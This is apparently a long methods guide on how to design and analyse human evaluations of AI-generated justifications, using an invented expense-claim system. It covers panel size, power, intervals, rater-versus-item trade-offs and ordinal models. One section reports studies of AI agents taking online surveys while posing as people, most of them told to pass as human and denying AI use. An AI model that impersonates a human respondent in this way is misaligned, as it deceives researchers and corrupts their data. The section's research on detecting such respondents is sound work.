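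A varied panel of 24 cannot provide an estimate for each group. Four of the six invented members over 60 (67%) preferred version A, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval from about 30% to 90%. Most older employees may prefer B, or nearly all of them may prefer A. Among the other 18 members, 14 (78%) preferred A, but this difference doesn't show that older staff were less keen. If one more of the six had chosen A, their share would have been 83%, higher than that of the other members. Even if the panel had 60 older members and 40 of them preferred A, the interval would run from 54% to 77%. A developer who splits the panel by age, then gender, then department will also eventually find a group that looks unusual by chance.

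*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 participants from one university course, three times as many as the invented panel. Several demographic categories contained only one person, so the paper describes the group as a whole and makes no comparisons within it.

Comments from a small group are still useful. If two of the six older members complain that the text in the decision email is too small, the developer should enlarge it without waiting to estimate what percentage of older people have the same problem.

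### How much demographic labels explain

Quotas for age, gender and ethnicity help most when these characteristics affect the ratings. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from studies of people labelling harmful or offensive text, and the findings vary a lot.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines how people label tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographic characteristics and random error accounted for the other 8%. Neither age nor gender made a significant difference, but annotators from Africa were much less likely than others to call a tweet sexist (odds ratio 0.06, where 1 means no difference). A characteristic can therefore explain little of the overall variation and still matter greatly for one group. The 92% also depends on which tweets were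 chosen. If some are plainly sexist and others plainly harmless, the tweets will account for most of the variation. With ten justifications of similar quality, differences between readers could account for a larger share.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports a similar pattern for about 3,000 labelling assignments on social media posts about US elections. The associations with demographics were detectable but mostly small. The strongest, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, had a Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For a yes-or-no label, squaring this statistic gives the share of the variation that the characteristic accounts for, which here is about 7%. The invented developer did not balance the panel on ideology.

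How well demographics predict ratings also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five sets of ratings. Demographics predicted ratings of toxic comments and of doctor-patient conversations fairly well, with age especially informative. They predicted judgements about the safety of AI conversations poorly, although each conversation had 123 ratings.

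None of these tasks involved judging a system's reasons for a decision. For expense claims, a person's age will probably matter less than whether they know the rule, how often they claim, and whether the system has ever refused one of their claims. The developer can ask about these in three short questions, and should use the answers to choose the panel.

### Experts and lay readers

Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared the two kinds of reader directly in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They used 20 conversation snippets in which people had asked an AI system about its predictions of loan approval or diabetes risk. Each snippet had two possible answers to the person's question, one from a fixed template and one from a language model. The raters were nine AI experts and 11 lay people from the researchers' own networks. They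 saw the prediction and the information behind it, and the researchers told them to count anything beyond this information as incorrect.

Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. They differed on factual correctness, which they rated from 1 to 5:

| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Lay readers, all answers | 3.59 | 3.79 |
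| Experts, answers about feature importance | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Lay readers, answers about feature importance | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts found the language model less accurate than the templates. On average, the lay readers found it more accurate, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = .42), so the safest reading is that they saw no difference.

The table also shows that the two groups gave the language model's answers almost the same overall score, which contradicts the explanation that fluent writing led lay readers to overrate them. The groups disagreed about the templates, which the lay readers scored nearly a full point lower. Feustel and colleagues mention that the templates were sometimes technical and less polished, so lay readers may have mistaken stiff writing for inaccuracy.

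Answers about feature importance (how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction) contained mistakes. The language model sometimes misread which direction on a bar chart was good. Experts marked these answers down heavily. Lay readers marked them down much less and still tended to prefer them to the templates.

This study provides weak support for any precise figure. Only three experts and four lay readers rated all 20 snippets, and a technical fault hid some of the charts. Agreement on factual correctness was close to zero in both groups (.02 and .04, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though the researchers calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. If experts cannot agree on which answers are accurate, a developer needs to establish the facts before the survey rather than average the panel's ratings.

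Expertise should also be tested. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed a clause from real contracts and asked readers to predict what it had contained. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59%, and language models reached 88%. Going by job title, most people would have expected a wider gap between the lawyers and the other human readers. The invented developer can test each would-be expert on five claims with known answers.

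Lay readers are the right panel for finding out whether ordinary people can follow a text and what they believe after reading it. If they rate a false justification as accurate, researchers learn something useful about how readers will react to it.

To judge accuracy, the developer needs people who know the subject, in this case the expense rule. Feustel and colleagues needed AI experts because their texts described charts of a model's behaviour, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of itemised receipts. Experts are a poor choice for judging clarity because they fill gaps in a text from memory without noticing.

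Employees who have had claims refused can say whether they learned what they needed from a justification, such as which document to send next. They are the right panel for questions about contesting a decision, and finance staff or paid strangers cannot replace them.

A developer who needs more than one kind of reader should report each group's ratings separately. If Feustel and colleagues had pooled all their ratings of factual correctness, the templates would have scored about 4.0 and the language model 3.8, which would have hidden that only the experts saw a clear difference.

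### How widely researchers generalise

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which people judged AI explanations. Of these, 88.2% gave no reason for the number of participants, such as a calculation, a rule of thumb or a limited budget, and 68.2% drew unrestricted conclusions, for example about "people" or "users" in general. Among studies with statistical analyses, those with unrestricted conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the others, although they did when Peters and Carman left out 14 papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

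Many researchers also neglected participants' backgrounds. Earlier work had repeatedly found that people with technical training respond differently to AI explanations. Yet of the 152 studies meant to test lay users, 70.4% contained no evidence that researchers had asked participants about such training, and most of these studies still generalised broadly.

The 68.2% comes from a strict test, in which one unrestricted sentence was enough to put a paper in that category even if the rest was careful. Even the present tense could count as unrestricted, so Peters and Carman would rewrite "People prefer item-centric" explanations as "Participants preferred" them. The figure therefore describes how researchers wrote, and some of their broad conclusions may well be true. It also describes past practice. The lack of power calculations in the newer review by Mei and colleagues suggests that researchers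 still don't justify their sample sizes, but that review covers a different field, so the two cannot show a trend.

"Users prefer version A" is far too broad a conclusion to draw from the invented panel. The developer could instead write, "Of 24 employees we drew at random from the claims list, 18 preferred version A on the ten claims we showed them." Readers can then judge how far to trust the result for other people and other claims.

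### People who answer with a chatbot

A developer who recruits strangers online also has to check whether they wrote their own answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about privacy and drones with 250 people in July and August 2025. The researchers logged copying and pasting, and they flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI.

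This check flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older site for paid online work. The researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot. The Prolific figure is also based on just four flagged people, which gives an interval from about 3% to 19%.

The flagged answers would be especially harmful to a panel meant to find objections. When the survey asked how drone operators should handle people's data, flagged answers typically covered four themes, compared with one for the others, and were more alike. Ordinary respondents asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often. A developer reading such flagged answers would find a long list of sensible concerns that no employee had raised, and would miss how much people cared about deletion.

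Flagged respondents also answered six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the others. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Careless clicking is at least as likely to explain these differences as the chatbots' opinions are. Only 67.4% of flagged respondents passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9% of the others, while all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried passed it.

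A few such respondents can change a small panel's result. Suppose three of the 24 members of the invented panel used a chatbot, and all three voted for version A. Without them, A has 15 of 21 votes. The interval now runs from about 50% to 86%, so the evidence for any preference is marginal.

The same share of false answers would bias a large survey just as much, but in large surveys that share varies little from one sample to the next, so researchers can estimate it and allow for it. If 8% of people on a platform use chatbots, a panel of 24 will contain two of them on average, but about one panel in eight will contain four or more, and the developer won't know whether theirs is one of those.

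Asking people not to use AI may help a little. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people who received this request, compared with four of 50 in the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which up to 24% of people used language models despite being told not to.

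Blocking the paste function worked badly on MTurk. At least 27.5% of respondents still seemed to have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. With pasting blocked, people who didn't want to do the survey typed useless answers instead. The result might be better on a platform with more conscientious members.

### Programs that pose as people

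Some respondents may not be people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

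The experiment shows what a program can do once it has access to a survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the program would also need an account with a believable history on a platform that checks identities and looks for suspicious patterns. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can repeat the test. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their first objection is sound regardless of those ties.

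*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* is the best field evidence so far, covering 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Automated respondents made up 11–16% of the sample on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform, and most looked like old-fashioned scripted bots. Differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents mattered several times more than automated responses did.

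According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and made the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and 124 completed by people. A tool that misses up to about 3% of AI-completed surveys could plausibly get all 125 right, and the trial could not show how the tool handles an agent its makers had never seen. These limits matter for a claim that 1% or fewer of respondents are automated.

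Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. They too found that data quality was high on some platforms but not on others. They recommend recruiting widely for a preliminary study and then inviting only the good respondents to the main one. This is a sensible way to exclude careless people, but a panel of proven careful readers will catch more wrong decisions than ordinary employees would. The developer should therefore not use such a panel to estimate how often employees catch them.

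The low counts may not last. Rilla and colleagues ran nine AI agents through the same survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. Some agents used free models on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the commercial ones cost between about $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had been paid £0.75. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Logging paste attempts caught two agents every time and the other seven never. Written answers distinguished the agents from people most clearly. Several agents ran on already old models, such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may be harder to catch.

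### Workable checks

| Check | What it can catch | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to use AI, and ask at the end whether they did | Honest users and some commercial agents | Anyone can lie, and a warning may give people the idea |
| Log copying and pasting | Text that someone brings in from a chatbot | Misses retyped answers and agents that type; participants must be told about it |
| Include an attention check | People who are not reading | Capable agents pass |
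| Ask about the person's own recent experience | Generic answers | A chatbot can invent an experience, and readers disagree about what sounds invented |
| Watch people take the survey, in a room or on a call | Nearly all chatbot use | Takes staff time, and people may be more polite when somebody is watching |

Asking respondents not to use AI works better against agents than against people. When Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents, Gemini's agent refused to take their survey at all. Claude's agent completed it about half the time, but never when the survey included this request. Perplexity's agent completed that version in seven of 30 attempts. The agents that finished a survey usually admitted to being AI. The nine agents in Rilla and colleagues' study had instructions to pass as human, and only one regularly admitted using AI.

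Speed is a poor sign of chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed answers from language models, and 28 of those listed unusually fast completion as a sign. But the respondents Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Very fast answers are still worth excluding, because nobody can read ten justifications in a minute.

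Unusual timing can also mislead. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, patterns in response times led the researchers to suspect that bots had entered one of their Prolific data sets, but they later accepted that the patterns could not establish this.

Good questions help more. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* recommends asking about specific, recent personal experience. The hypothetical developer could ask, "Think of the last claim you filed. What did you have to look up before you sent it?" If the employee agrees, finance could then compare the answer with the claim.

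When few people cheat, many of an automatic detector's flags can be wrong. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that the company's detector of AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine ones, and that 98.7% of its flags were correct in the company's own test. The second figure depends on how many AI answers the test contained. If only 1% of real submissions came from AI and the detector caught every one, more than a third of its flags would be wrong. A flag is a reason to read someone's answers closely, but should not be enough to exclude them.

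*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) shows how to report these steps. Its researchers told 200 people not to use ChatGPT, turned on Prolific's detector, included three attention checks and read every written answer. Two participants each failed one attention check, but the researchers kept them because their other answers made sense, and explained the decision in the paper.

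With a panel of only 24, the invented company can use the most reliable check in the table. It can invite employees from its own list and have someone sit with each of them for half an hour, which rules out anonymous respondents and makes it hard to consult a chatbot unnoticed. That someone should not be the developer, because few people will criticise a system in front of whoever built it.

If the developer recruits online, the rules for excluding people must be in writing before anyone looks at the votes. Excluding two people who voted for version A would lower its share from 75% to 73%, and excluding two who voted for B would raise it to 82%.

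## Deciding how many people and how many justifications

The number of people in a survey should depend on what the company will do with the answer. Suppose version A in the invented example costs £20,000 a year more to run than version B, and the finance director would pay that only if at least 65% of employees preferred it. The developer then needs a panel large enough to detect a 65% preference. A panel large enough to detect a 52% preference would waste money, because the company would keep B at 52% anyway.

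Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means accepting that they will miss a difference of the chosen size one time in five. With the usual 5% significance threshold, a vote between two versions needs roughly this many people:

| Smallest share preferring A that would change the decision | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 75% | 30 |
| 65% | 90 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |

The number of people needed roughly quadruples when the preference is half as far from an even split. The hypothetical panel of 24 has 80% power to detect a preference only if about 80% of employees share it.

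For ratings, researchers usually use a standardised difference, which is the average difference divided by a standard deviation. If each of the 24 people rates both versions, the developer can subtract each person's average rating for B from their average for A. The panel has 80% power to detect an average difference of about 0.6 times the standard deviation of these differences. If that standard deviation is 0.5 rating points, the detectable difference is 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

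If 12 people rated only version A and 12 others rated only version B, the standardised difference would have to be about 1.2 to be detected. Some people rate everything highly, and if several of them land in the same group by chance, they create a difference unrelated to the versions. When everyone rates both versions, this generosity cancels out. A developer who has to use separate groups needs about 45 people in each to detect a standardised difference of 0.6.

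Planning a study around the difference found in a small pilot is risky. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) used a pilot with 15 people to plan *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, a study of explanations attached to search answers. They calculated that they needed 16 people to detect an effect of explanation quality and 56 to detect an effect of presenting explanations as text or as graphics. Because several pairs of conditions would compare the two formats, they settled on 16 people in each of ten conditions, but the result for format was inconclusive.

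The pilot had three conditions, so each probably had about five people. A standardised difference estimated from two groups of five can easily be wrong by more than 1 in either direction, so the figure of 56 is little better than a guess. The pilot was more useful for testing the task, since participants complained about its length and the pay, and the researchers raised the pay. Developers should also recruit spare people online, because Łajewska and colleagues had to discard 113 of the 273 submissions in the main study for failed attention checks.

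### Estimating power by simulation

Simple formulas cover a vote or a comparison of two averages. For anything more complicated, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulating the study before running it:

1. Choose the statistical test and the significance threshold for the final analysis.
2. Write down a process that could produce the data, including the smallest difference that matters. For the vote, this is just "each person has a 65% chance of preferring A".
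3. Have a computer generate one imaginary survey with the planned number of people and items.
4. Run the test on the imaginary data, and record whether the result is significant and in the right direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The share of imaginary surveys that succeed is the power.
6. Try other sample sizes and other plausible assumptions.

Card and colleagues illustrate this with two chat systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. The power is about 30% with 25 people and over 80% with 100. With the invented panel of 24, it is only 21%, because a significant result still requires at least 18 people to agree, and 18 is a larger share of 24 than of 25. A developer can find such quirks by simulation but not with a smooth formula.

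Simulating ratings requires more assumptions. Card and colleagues used seven numbers: the average rating, the difference between the systems, how much people vary in generosity and in which system they favour, how much items vary in their average rating and in which system does better on them, and the remaining random variation. Researchers can estimate these from earlier studies of similar tasks, and should try a range of values when they are unsure.

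Borrowing the numbers from another field is risky. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives a worked example in which differences between people account for 29% of the variation and differences between items for 6%. The effect under study hardly changes in size, and its variation across people and its variation across items each account for less than 0.1% of the total. Preferences between justifications probably vary much more. For example, a reader may prefer a short text for a simple taxi receipt and a longer one for a disputed hotel bill.

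Card and colleagues also used the method to examine common practice in their field. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. The most common design had three raters per item, and 69% of experiments had 100 items or fewer. In simulations with typical amounts of variation, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually little variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale with 100 items took ten or more raters per item.

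*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem in comparisons of programs that summarise news articles. When two programs performed similarly, 100 articles gave about 20% power and 500 gave about 50%. The systems in both papers are now old, but detecting a given difference still takes the same number of ratings.

Card and colleagues advise against using the difference a study found to calculate its statistical power afterwards. That difference is as noisy as the study, so the calculation adds nothing to the original result.

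### Exaggerated and reversed results

Significant results from small panels with low power tend to exaggerate the difference, and some point in the wrong direction. Reaching significance despite low power therefore does not make a result especially convincing.

Under the invented developer's 18-vote rule, any announced winner has at least 75% of the vote. If the true share is 65%, every announcement must overstate it. The table shows what would happen if the developer repeated the survey many times with new panels:

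| True share preferring A | Surveys that announce a winner | Announcements that name B | Average vote for A when A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.5% | 26% | 77% |
| 55% | 4% | 7% | 77% |
| 65% | 21% | almost none | 78% |
| 75% | 61% | almost none | 81% |

When A's true share is 65%, it is 15 points above an even split, but the average significant result puts it 28 points above. With 100 people the exaggeration nearly disappears, because the average significant result is about 66.5%. Reversed results are a danger mainly when the versions are almost equally popular. When A's true share is 52%, about one significant result in four favors the wrong version.

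The invented panel's 18 votes only just reached the threshold. Unless the developer had other reasons to expect a lopsided preference, the true share is probably below 75%. The developer should report the interval of 55% to 88% along with the percentage, and should not assume when planning the next study that 75% of employees prefer A.

This also distorts published research if people mostly publish significant results. Card and colleagues checked for this distortion in their collection. Studies with more items reported slightly smaller differences, as expected, but the correlation was weak and could easily have been due to chance (−.07, p = .32).

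### What 240 ratings are worth

The invented survey produced 240 ratings of version A, ten from each of 24 people. A person who rates one justification highly will tend to rate the next one highly too, so the tenth rating from the same person adds less information than a rating from somebody new.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each person gives *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *r*, then

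design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Suppose the correlation is 0.3. With ten ratings each, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 240 ratings carry about as much information about version A's average as 240 / 3.7 = 65 independent ratings would. A developer who treats them as independent will calculate an interval about half as wide as it should be.

More ratings from the same people barely help. With 20 ratings each, the panel would provide the equivalent of 72 independent ratings, and with 50 each, 76. It could never provide more than 80. Doubling the panel to 48 people, with ten ratings each, would provide 130.

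The loss is usually smaller when the developer compares A with B, because a generous person rates both versions generously. The remaining loss arises because some people consistently favour A and others consistently favour B.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. The researchers repeatedly resampled real ratings to simulate studies comparing two systems. In one data set, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments. The researchers needed 500 ratings to show that one system was more accurate when they ignored this batching, and 2,500 when they accounted for it. The fivefold increase is approximate because they tested only a few sample sizes, but a developer who ignored the batches would have planned far too small a study.

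### Ten claims are also a sample

The developer also has to generalise from the ten claims to all the others the system will handle. Version A may do well on restaurant bills and badly on mileage, and if seven of the ten happen to be restaurant bills, A will look better than it is. Asking more people about the same ten claims doesn't fix this.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the developer repeated the study with new people and new claims. For the average difference between A and B, its square is approximately

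(variation between people / number of people) + (variation between claims / number of claims) + (leftover variation / number of comparisons)

A comparison here means one person rating both versions on one claim. Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one.

Suppose A's advantage over B has a standard deviation of 0.4 points from person to person and 0.4 from claim to claim, with about 0.95 left over. These assumptions fit the earlier calculation, in which 24 people had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 points. That calculation was only about these ten claims. If the developer wants to generalise to other claims, the results are worse:

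| Design | Comparisons | Standard error | Approximate power to detect 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 people, the same 10 claims | 240 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 240 people, the same 10 claims | 2,400 | 0.13 | 55% |
| 24 people, each reading 10 of 40 claims | 240 | 0.12 | 68% |
| 24 people, each reading all 40 claims | 960 | 0.11 | 78% |

Recruiting ten times as many people would raise the power from 40% to only 55%, and even an unlimited number would not raise it much further. Spreading the same 240 comparisons over 40 claims, with six readers per claim, would raise the power more without giving anyone more to read. Finance would have to prepare 30 more claims and work out the right decision for each, but that is probably easier than recruiting 216 more people.

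*Internet-based language production research with overt articulation* (2021) reports an initial calculation that 36 people would give 80% power. After collecting data from 96 people, the researchers recalculated and allowed the effect to differ between items. The power was now only 72% for a button-press task and 60% for a task in which people named things aloud. The original plan also relied on laboratory data, so variation between items may not explain the whole drop. But further simulations suggested that adding items would help more than adding people.

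The same reasoning applies when a developer repeats a survey to check its result. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) recommends using new items as well as new people, and often more items than before. If the developer in the invented example showed the same ten claims to another 24 employees, A could win again because those claims were unrepresentative.

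### More raters or more items

Several research groups have asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings between raters and items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice using real ratings of content such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They created one imaginary system whose answers matched people's and another whose answers contained added noise, then looked for the design that needed the fewest ratings to tell the two apart.

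The best design depended on how the researchers scored the systems. On a data set about offensive language, they needed 2,500 ratings to measure how often each system agreed with the majority of raters, and two raters per item worked best. When they instead compared each system with the full spread of people's answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, and 140 raters per item worked best. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that researchers should add items if they care about the majority view and raters if they care about the range of opinion. They say that researchers often need more than ten raters per item. In the 2026 version of *Forest vs Tree*, the designs that needed the fewest ratings nearly always had more than ten raters per item.

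The advice to add items when the majority view matters is sound, but the figure of 140 raters per item needs caution because, with 1,000 ratings, it leaves only seven items. Seven items are enough in the simulation because the researchers added noise to the weaker system's answers on every item, so almost any seven would show the difference. Real justifications may be better on some claims and worse on others. With the same data, score and 1,000 ratings, the best design changed to seven raters per item when the researchers looked for the narrowest 95% interval instead of the most significant result. They have not yet tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

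Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, similarly found that whether to add raters or items depends on how systems are scored. When they measured the average size of each system's errors, adding raters helped most, and even with 1,000 items they needed at least 25 raters per item. When they counted the items on which each system did better, adding items helped more. They treated all ratings as independent, so studies in which people rate many items may need even more raters.

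Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend that machine translation studies with a fixed budget use only one rater for each translation, rather than a large crowd, and cover as many documents as possible. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked the errors in machine translations, and then simulated smaller studies to see which designs ranked the translation systems consistently. They also found that the same rater should judge every system's translation of a given document, so that a strict rater doesn't penalise only one system.

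These findings may differ because the largest source of variation depends on the task. Trained translators who use shared rules to look for errors may vary less than the documents they assess. People judging whether a comment is offensive can disagree strongly about the same comment. Riley and colleagues warn that their recommendation may not hold for other tasks.

The hypothetical developer is interested in many claims and can ask each employee to read only about ten, so 40 claims with six readers each is a reasonable compromise. But a standard refusal notice sent to thousands of employees is a single text, so the developer should show it to as many people as possible.

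### When nobody reports a problem

Suppose none of the 24 people reports a serious problem with version A, such as misunderstanding what to do after a refusal. The true rate among employees could still plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 12%. If it were 12%, a random panel of 24 would include nobody with such a problem about 5% of the time.

For *n* people and no reported problems, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

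1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* above about 20, the limit is close to 3 / *n*. To get the limit below 1%, the developer would need about 300 people, all reporting no problem. In a company with 5,000 employees, 12% is 600 people.

The number of claims matters too, because the 24 people all read the same ten justifications. If the developer drew the ten claims at random and none of the justifications contained a false statement, up to 26% of all the system's justifications could still contain one. Having 24 people read each justification makes them less likely to miss a false statement in those ten, but it cannot reveal false statements in the others. A developer who wants to know how often the justifications are false should have finance check a few hundred of them once, rather than have 24 people check the same ten.

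### What small panels do well

A small panel is good at finding faults, because one clear example is enough to show a fault exists. If three in ten readers would stumble over a sentence, a panel of eight has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. The developer can then rewrite the sentence and show it to another eight people, which usually improves the text more than showing the first draft to 80. The same method works for testing the questionnaire.

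Small panels can also show that a reaction occurs and, if it is very common, that it is not rare. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person three kinds of explanation, one at a time, and asked four questions about each. No single explanation contained the answers to all four.

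The participants mostly understood what the explanations showed. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead invented a way to work it out. One explanation used curves to show how the score would change if a single detail of the application changed. All nine participants tried to use the curves to decide which details had mattered most to the current score, even though the curves cannot show this. Showing them all three explanations together did not reliably correct the mistake.

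If these nine people were a random sample, the result would suggest that at least 72% of the population would make the same mistake. They had answered flyers on social media, so that percentage isn't reliable, but the mistake is clearly not rare among people like them. The interviews also showed how people reasoned their way into the mistake, which a rating survey would have missed. Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question and offers one that can. To measure whether the chatbot helped, they needed a larger study than the nine interviews that had revealed the problem. They tested it on 316 people and found that it helped.

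A small panel can also settle a low-stakes decision. If versions A and B cost the same and the company could easily switch back later, the developer can choose whichever version gets more votes, even if the result is not statistically significant. If 65% of employees prefer A, a majority of a 24-person panel will choose A 91% of the time and B only 4% of the time, with ties making up the rest. This is a sensible way to pick a version, but it does not justify announcing that employees prefer it.

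A small panel is also enough to detect a very large effect. If 20 of 24 people can say what document to send after reading version A, and only four can after reading version B, the developer does not need more people to conclude that A is clearer for the claims the panel read.

### A few people measured many times

In some fields, such as vision and hearing, researchers routinely study a handful of people and measure each person hundreds or thousands of times. With so many measurements, a researcher can establish the effect separately in each person, so each new participant serves as a repetition of the experiment.

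Simulations in *Power Contours* show that researchers can use fewer people and take more measurements from each with almost no loss of power, provided that the effect runs in the same direction in everyone and only its size varies. According to the paper, this condition is plausible for many tasks involving the senses and thinking, but there is no strong evidence about when it holds.

Even in research on reaction times, more people are usually better. *How Many Participants?* (2023) simulated experiments by drawing different numbers of people and responses from a dataset in which more than 400 people had each responded to about 4,000 spoken words. Statistical power rose sharply between about 10 and 30 people. For a fixed total number of responses, dividing them among many people generally worked best, even if each person gave only a few.

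This approach suits justifications poorly for two more reasons. People remember a text they have read, so a second rating is not a fresh measurement. Somebody who reads several hundred justifications will learn how the system works, get bored, or both, and will no longer read them as an employee who sees two a year would.

The approach does suit people who read justifications as part of their job. Suppose three members of the invented company's finance team each check 400 claims over two months, 100 of which the system has decided wrongly. The developer randomly hides the justifications on half the claims. If one checker catches 20 of 50 wrong decisions without justifications and 35 of 50 with them, the improvement is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 49, which is good evidence about this checker. If the other two improve by similar amounts, the developer has evidence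 about a quarter of the 12-person team, but very little about the employees who file the claims.

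## Analysing the answers

The vote is the easiest result of the invented survey to analyse, because each of the 24 people cast exactly one. Eighteen of them (75%) chose version A. An exact test assumes that employees have no preference, so each vote is like a coin toss. Under that assumption, the chance of A getting at least 18 votes is 1.13%. An equally lopsided vote for B would have been just as surprising, so the developer doubles the figure and reports a two-sided p-value of .023.

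The 95% interval of about 55% to 88% comes from Wilson's formula. For a share *p* of *n* people, with *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The better-known formula for a confidence interval, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small panels. If all 24 people had chosen A, it would give a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's formula would give 86% to 100%.

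If the developer drew the panel at random, the vote is fairly good evidence that most employees prefer A on these ten claims. The p-value of .023 is the chance of a vote at least this lopsided if employees have no preference, not the chance that they have no preference. If one of the 18 had voted for B, the p-value would have been .064, above the usual threshold of .05, but the interval would have moved only slightly, to 51% to 85%. (It still excludes 50% because Wilson's formula is an approximation and the test is exact.) The evidence would have been only a little weaker, so the developer should report "18 of 24 (75%, 95% interval 55% to 88%)" and not just that the result was significant.

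The vote doesn't measure how much better people think A is than B. Somebody who barely prefers A counts as much as somebody who can't stand B. The ratings contain more information about this, but they are harder to analyse.

### A model for the ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 have an order, but the steps between them may be unequal. A respondent may see little difference between "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree", but a much larger one between "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree" (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019).

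Unequal steps between ratings can change which version has the higher average. Suppose half the readers give A a 5 and half give it a 2, while 60% give B a 3 and 40% give it a 4. A's average is 3.5 and B's is 3.4. But if the step from 2 to 3 is twice as large as the others, the five ratings should count as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Then A averages 4.0 and B averages 4.4.

In an ordinal regression, the developer does not have to decide how large the steps are. The model assumes that a reader's opinion of a justification can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, and that four thresholds divide this scale into the five ratings. The software estimates the thresholds from the data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend a mixed-effects version, which also allows for differences between people and between items. For the invented survey it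 is

probability of rating *k* = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

η = (β + *v* + *s*) × *x* + *u* + *w*

The terms are:

- *x* is 1 for version A and 0 for version B.
- β is A's average advantage, which is what the developer wants to know.
- *u* is the reader's generosity.
- *v* is how much more, or less, than average this reader favours A.
- *w* is how well readers like the justifications for this claim, whichever version produced them.
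- *s* is how much better, or worse, than average A does on this claim.
- η adds these up to give the typical opinion of this reader about this justification.
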